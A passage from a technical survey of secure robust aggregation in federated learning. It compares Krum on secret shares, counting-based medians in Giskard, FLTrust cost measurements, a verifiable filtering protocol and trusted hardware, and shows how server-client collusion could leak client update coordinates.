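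He et al. argue that server 2 cannot reconstruct any update from the distances, because shifting or rotating all the updates together leaves the distances unchanged. The argument no longer holds once the server knows some of the updates, as it would if it controlled or colluded with a few clients.

Suppose an honest client sends (3, −2, 1) and two colluding clients send (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Their squared distances from the honest update are 14 and 9. If the honest update's first coordinate is x, these distances differ by x² − (x − 1)² = 2x − 1. The difference here is 5, so x = 3.

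A server that sees all pairwise distances and controls two clients can read one chosen coordinate of every other client's update. If it controls k + 1 clients, it can read k coordinates. The false updates these clients send can be small enough to do no noticeable harm, and the attack works even if Krum rejects them, because the server has already seen the distances.

In the text model with one weight per word, two such clients would be enough to find out who had typed a particular word. Recovering a complete update with a million coordinates would take about a million known updates, so this attack works better for learning specific facts about a client than for copying its update.

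So et al. explicitly exclude collusion between the server and clients. He et al. say their servers may collude with malicious clients, but their proof for server 2 doesn't cover the case where that server knows some of the updates.

They also sketch a version that keeps the distances hidden by adding a third server. The servers compare and sort the distances as shares and reveal only the sum of the selected updates. They give no measurements for this version, and they leave unclear how the third server can pick out the lowest scores without learning the comparison results.

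### Why a median is harder than Krum

Comparing two hidden numbers takes much more work than multiplying them, because the servers have to process shares of each binary digit separately to determine which number is larger.

Most of Krum's operations are multiplications, and it compares numbers only at the end. The servers need at least about 52,000 comparisons to sort the 99 distances for each of 100 clients and then the 100 scores. For a median or trimmed mean, they would have to sort 100 values in every coordinate, which takes at least about 525 comparisons per coordinate. For a model with a million parameters, that is at least about 525 million comparisons, roughly 10,000 times as many as Krum needs.

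*Giskard* avoids these comparisons by finding the median through counting. For each coordinate, every client receives a threshold and compares its own value with it, which requires no cryptography because it knows that value. The client submits a hidden 1 if the value is at or below the threshold and a hidden 0 otherwise. The total shows whether the median lies above or below the threshold, and the next threshold halves the remaining range.

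In an example with the seven updates 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10, the search starts with the range from −16 to 16. No value is at or below 0, so the median is above 0. Five values are at or below 8, so the median is at most 8. After nine questions the range has shrunk to between 1.0625 and 1.125, and the protocol returns the midpoint, about 1.09, compared with the exact median of 1.1.

The protocol checks that each hidden answer is 0 or 1, so a malicious client can change each count by at most one. This is why the impossibility result for secure sums does not apply here.

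In principle, one server could run the same queries using ordinary secure aggregation with range proofs. RoFL's measured traffic was 51 MB per client with 262,000 parameters, so at that rate ten queries would take about 510 MB per client in every training round. The server would also learn how many clients fall below each threshold.

*Giskard* is designed for networks with no server. It arranges participants in a tree of small committees, which add up the answers and pass the totals upwards. It tolerates malicious participants as long as they make up less than a quarter of the network.

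For a single parameter, ten questions and 10% malicious participants, the busiest participant's calculated traffic is 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. These amounts are far too large for training a neural network. In the larger network, almost 90% of the busiest participant's traffic comes from generating random noise for differential privacy. The closest competing design needs even more traffic, up to 722 times as much when 1% of a million participants are malicious.

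The top committee adds the noise to the counts, so honest updates stay as close together as they were, which is an advantage over noise that clients add themselves. In a plaintext simulation with 11,850 participants, 24% of them malicious, the counting method reached 63.1% accuracy under one strong attack with ε = 100. The median reached 10% when clients added noise before the comparison. However, ε = 100 gives very weak privacy.

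The median keeps its other weaknesses when the updates are hidden. In a plaintext test on CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data and 25 malicious clients out of 100, a model trained with the median reached at most 21% accuracy under one attack and 31% under another.

### How costs depend on trust in the servers

The choice of servers can affect the overhead more than the choice of rule. Gehlhar, Marx and colleagues (2023) compared 14 aggregation rules in *SAFEFL*, using a small linear classifier that recognises activities from smartphone data, with six malicious clients out of 30. DnC, FLTrust and a rule called FLAME stayed within 0.05 of the 0.97 accuracy that averaging reached without an attack. They chose FLTrust for hidden updates because it was the easiest of the three to run on shares.

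FLTrust compares each update only with the server's own, so 100 clients require 100 vector comparisons instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair. With a million parameters, this reduces the multiplications from about 5 billion to about 100 million. FLTrust also needs a clean dataset, which contained 100 examples in this test.

Gehlhar and colleagues measured FLTrust's traffic under several trust assumptions. With two honest-but-curious servers, it used 25.6 GB per round, 16 times as much as averaging. With three such servers that did not collude, it used 0.33 GB, about a 79th as much as with two. Each of the three servers can hold two of the three shares, so some server has both factors of every product needed, and the servers don't have to use Beaver triples.

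Protecting against a server that cheats requires more traffic. Traffic rose to 1.25 GB per round with three servers if at most one was corrupt, and to 382 GB with two servers. With three servers, two of which could be corrupt, it reached 1,144 GB. These are large amounts for a linear classifier. The servers were connected by a fast local network, so servers in different organisations would probably take longer.

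### A server that proves it ran the filter

None of this helps if the server ignores the rule and publishes a different model. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by requiring the server to prove that it filtered and averaged the updates correctly. The server still sees every update in plain form, and the proofs hide the updates only from other clients and outside auditors.

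1. Each client scales its update to a standard length and publishes commitments to its coordinates and its original length. It sends the actual values to the server.
2. The server adds up the scaled updates to obtain a reference direction.
3. It accepts every update whose direction is close enough to the reference, and commits to a hidden 1 for each accepted client and a hidden 0 for each rejected one.
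4. It averages the accepted updates at their original lengths and publishes proofs for every step.

The test in step 3 compares the cosine of the angle with a threshold. A cosine involves division and a square root, which are awkward to prove, so the server squares both sides and proves an inequality between whole numbers. It must also prove that the inner product isn't negative, because squaring would otherwise let through an update that points in exactly the opposite direction.

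Clients cannot tell from the proofs whether the server rejected their updates, which makes it harder for an attacker to adjust its updates to the threshold. However, the filter checks only direction, and step 4 restores the original lengths, so an attacker could send a very long update in an acceptable direction. The operator should therefore also set a strict length limit.

In the tests, the average accuracy loss was below 4%, and generating and checking the proofs took minutes. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately left the task of hiding updates from the server to future work. They group ByzSecAgg with BREA as systems that run rules similar to Multi-Krum on hidden updates, and note that such systems rarely deal with a server that manipulates the result.

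The table compares the systems. The costs are not directly comparable because the models, the number of clients and the methods of measurement differ.

| System | Rule | What privacy depends on | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, He and colleagues | any distance rule | the servers do not collude; one sees all distances | 5 clients, 1.2 million parameters | twice the upload per client; triples not counted |
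| BREA, So and colleagues | Multi-Krum | the server does not collude with clients; needs better commitments | 40 clients, MNIST classifier | no running times; client's work grows as dn² |
| Two servers, Gehlhar and colleagues | FLTrust | the servers are honest-but-curious and do not collude | 30 clients, linear classifier | 25.6 GB and 47 s per round |
| Three servers, Gehlhar and colleagues | FLTrust | the servers are honest-but-curious and no two collude | 30 clients, linear classifier | 0.33 GB and 19 s per round |
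| *Giskard* | median by counting | under a quarter of participants are malicious | 1,000 to a million participants, one parameter | 392 GB to 1.99 TB for the busiest participant (calculated) |
| Verifiable filter, Lesaignoux and colleagues | direction filter | the server is trusted with all updates | consortium setting | minutes for the proofs |

The three-server arrangement is the most practical of these for a consortium whose members have suitable clean data and can find three independent organisations to run the servers. With only two servers, the consortium can use Multi-Krum if its members accept that one server sees the distances between updates.

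### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment lets the server run any robust rule on plain updates instead of computing on shares. It is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read, even with full control of the operating system. Clients encrypt their updates for the program running inside, which decrypts them, applies the rule and releases only the new model. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite SEAR as a robust aggregation system that relies on such hardware.

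Clients need to know that the right program is running before they send anything. They check this through remote attestation:

1. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the program it has loaded.
2. The program generates an encryption key pair and keeps the private key inside the isolated memory.
3. The processor signs the hash and the public key with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
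4. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program whose source code it, or someone it trusts, has inspected.
5. If both match, the client encrypts its update with the public key.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is free of bugs. Clients also have to trust the manufacturer, because if its keys leaked, an attacker could use them to attest to a false environment.

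The main technical objection is that the machine's owner may still learn something from side channels, such as running time, power use or the order in which the program accesses memory. A sorting program, for example, may move values to different memory addresses depending on which is larger. Someone who observes those addresses could then work out the order of the clients' values without reading any of them.

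Programmers can reduce this leak by writing code that runs the same sequence of steps whatever the data. Krum's distance calculations already do this, since they go through every pair and every coordinate in a fixed order. In the selection step, the program can read all the updates and multiply each by 1 or 0, as the two servers do, instead of reading only the selected ones. A median needs a fixed sorting procedure for each coordinate, which takes more computation but is still much faster than comparing shares. Information can still leak in other ways, such as through power use or processor flaws.

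Using trusted hardware for privacy doesn't make a system robust. PPFL, one of the systems Gehlhar and colleagues compare, protects updates with trusted hardware but has no defence against poisoning. An operator has to check that the attested program contains a robust rule, and test that rule in the same way as one that runs on visible updates.

Clients' devices can also contain trusted hardware. A phone could use it to attest that unmodified training software produced its update. This would block updates that an attacker wrote directly, but it would not stop an attacker from feeding false data to that software.
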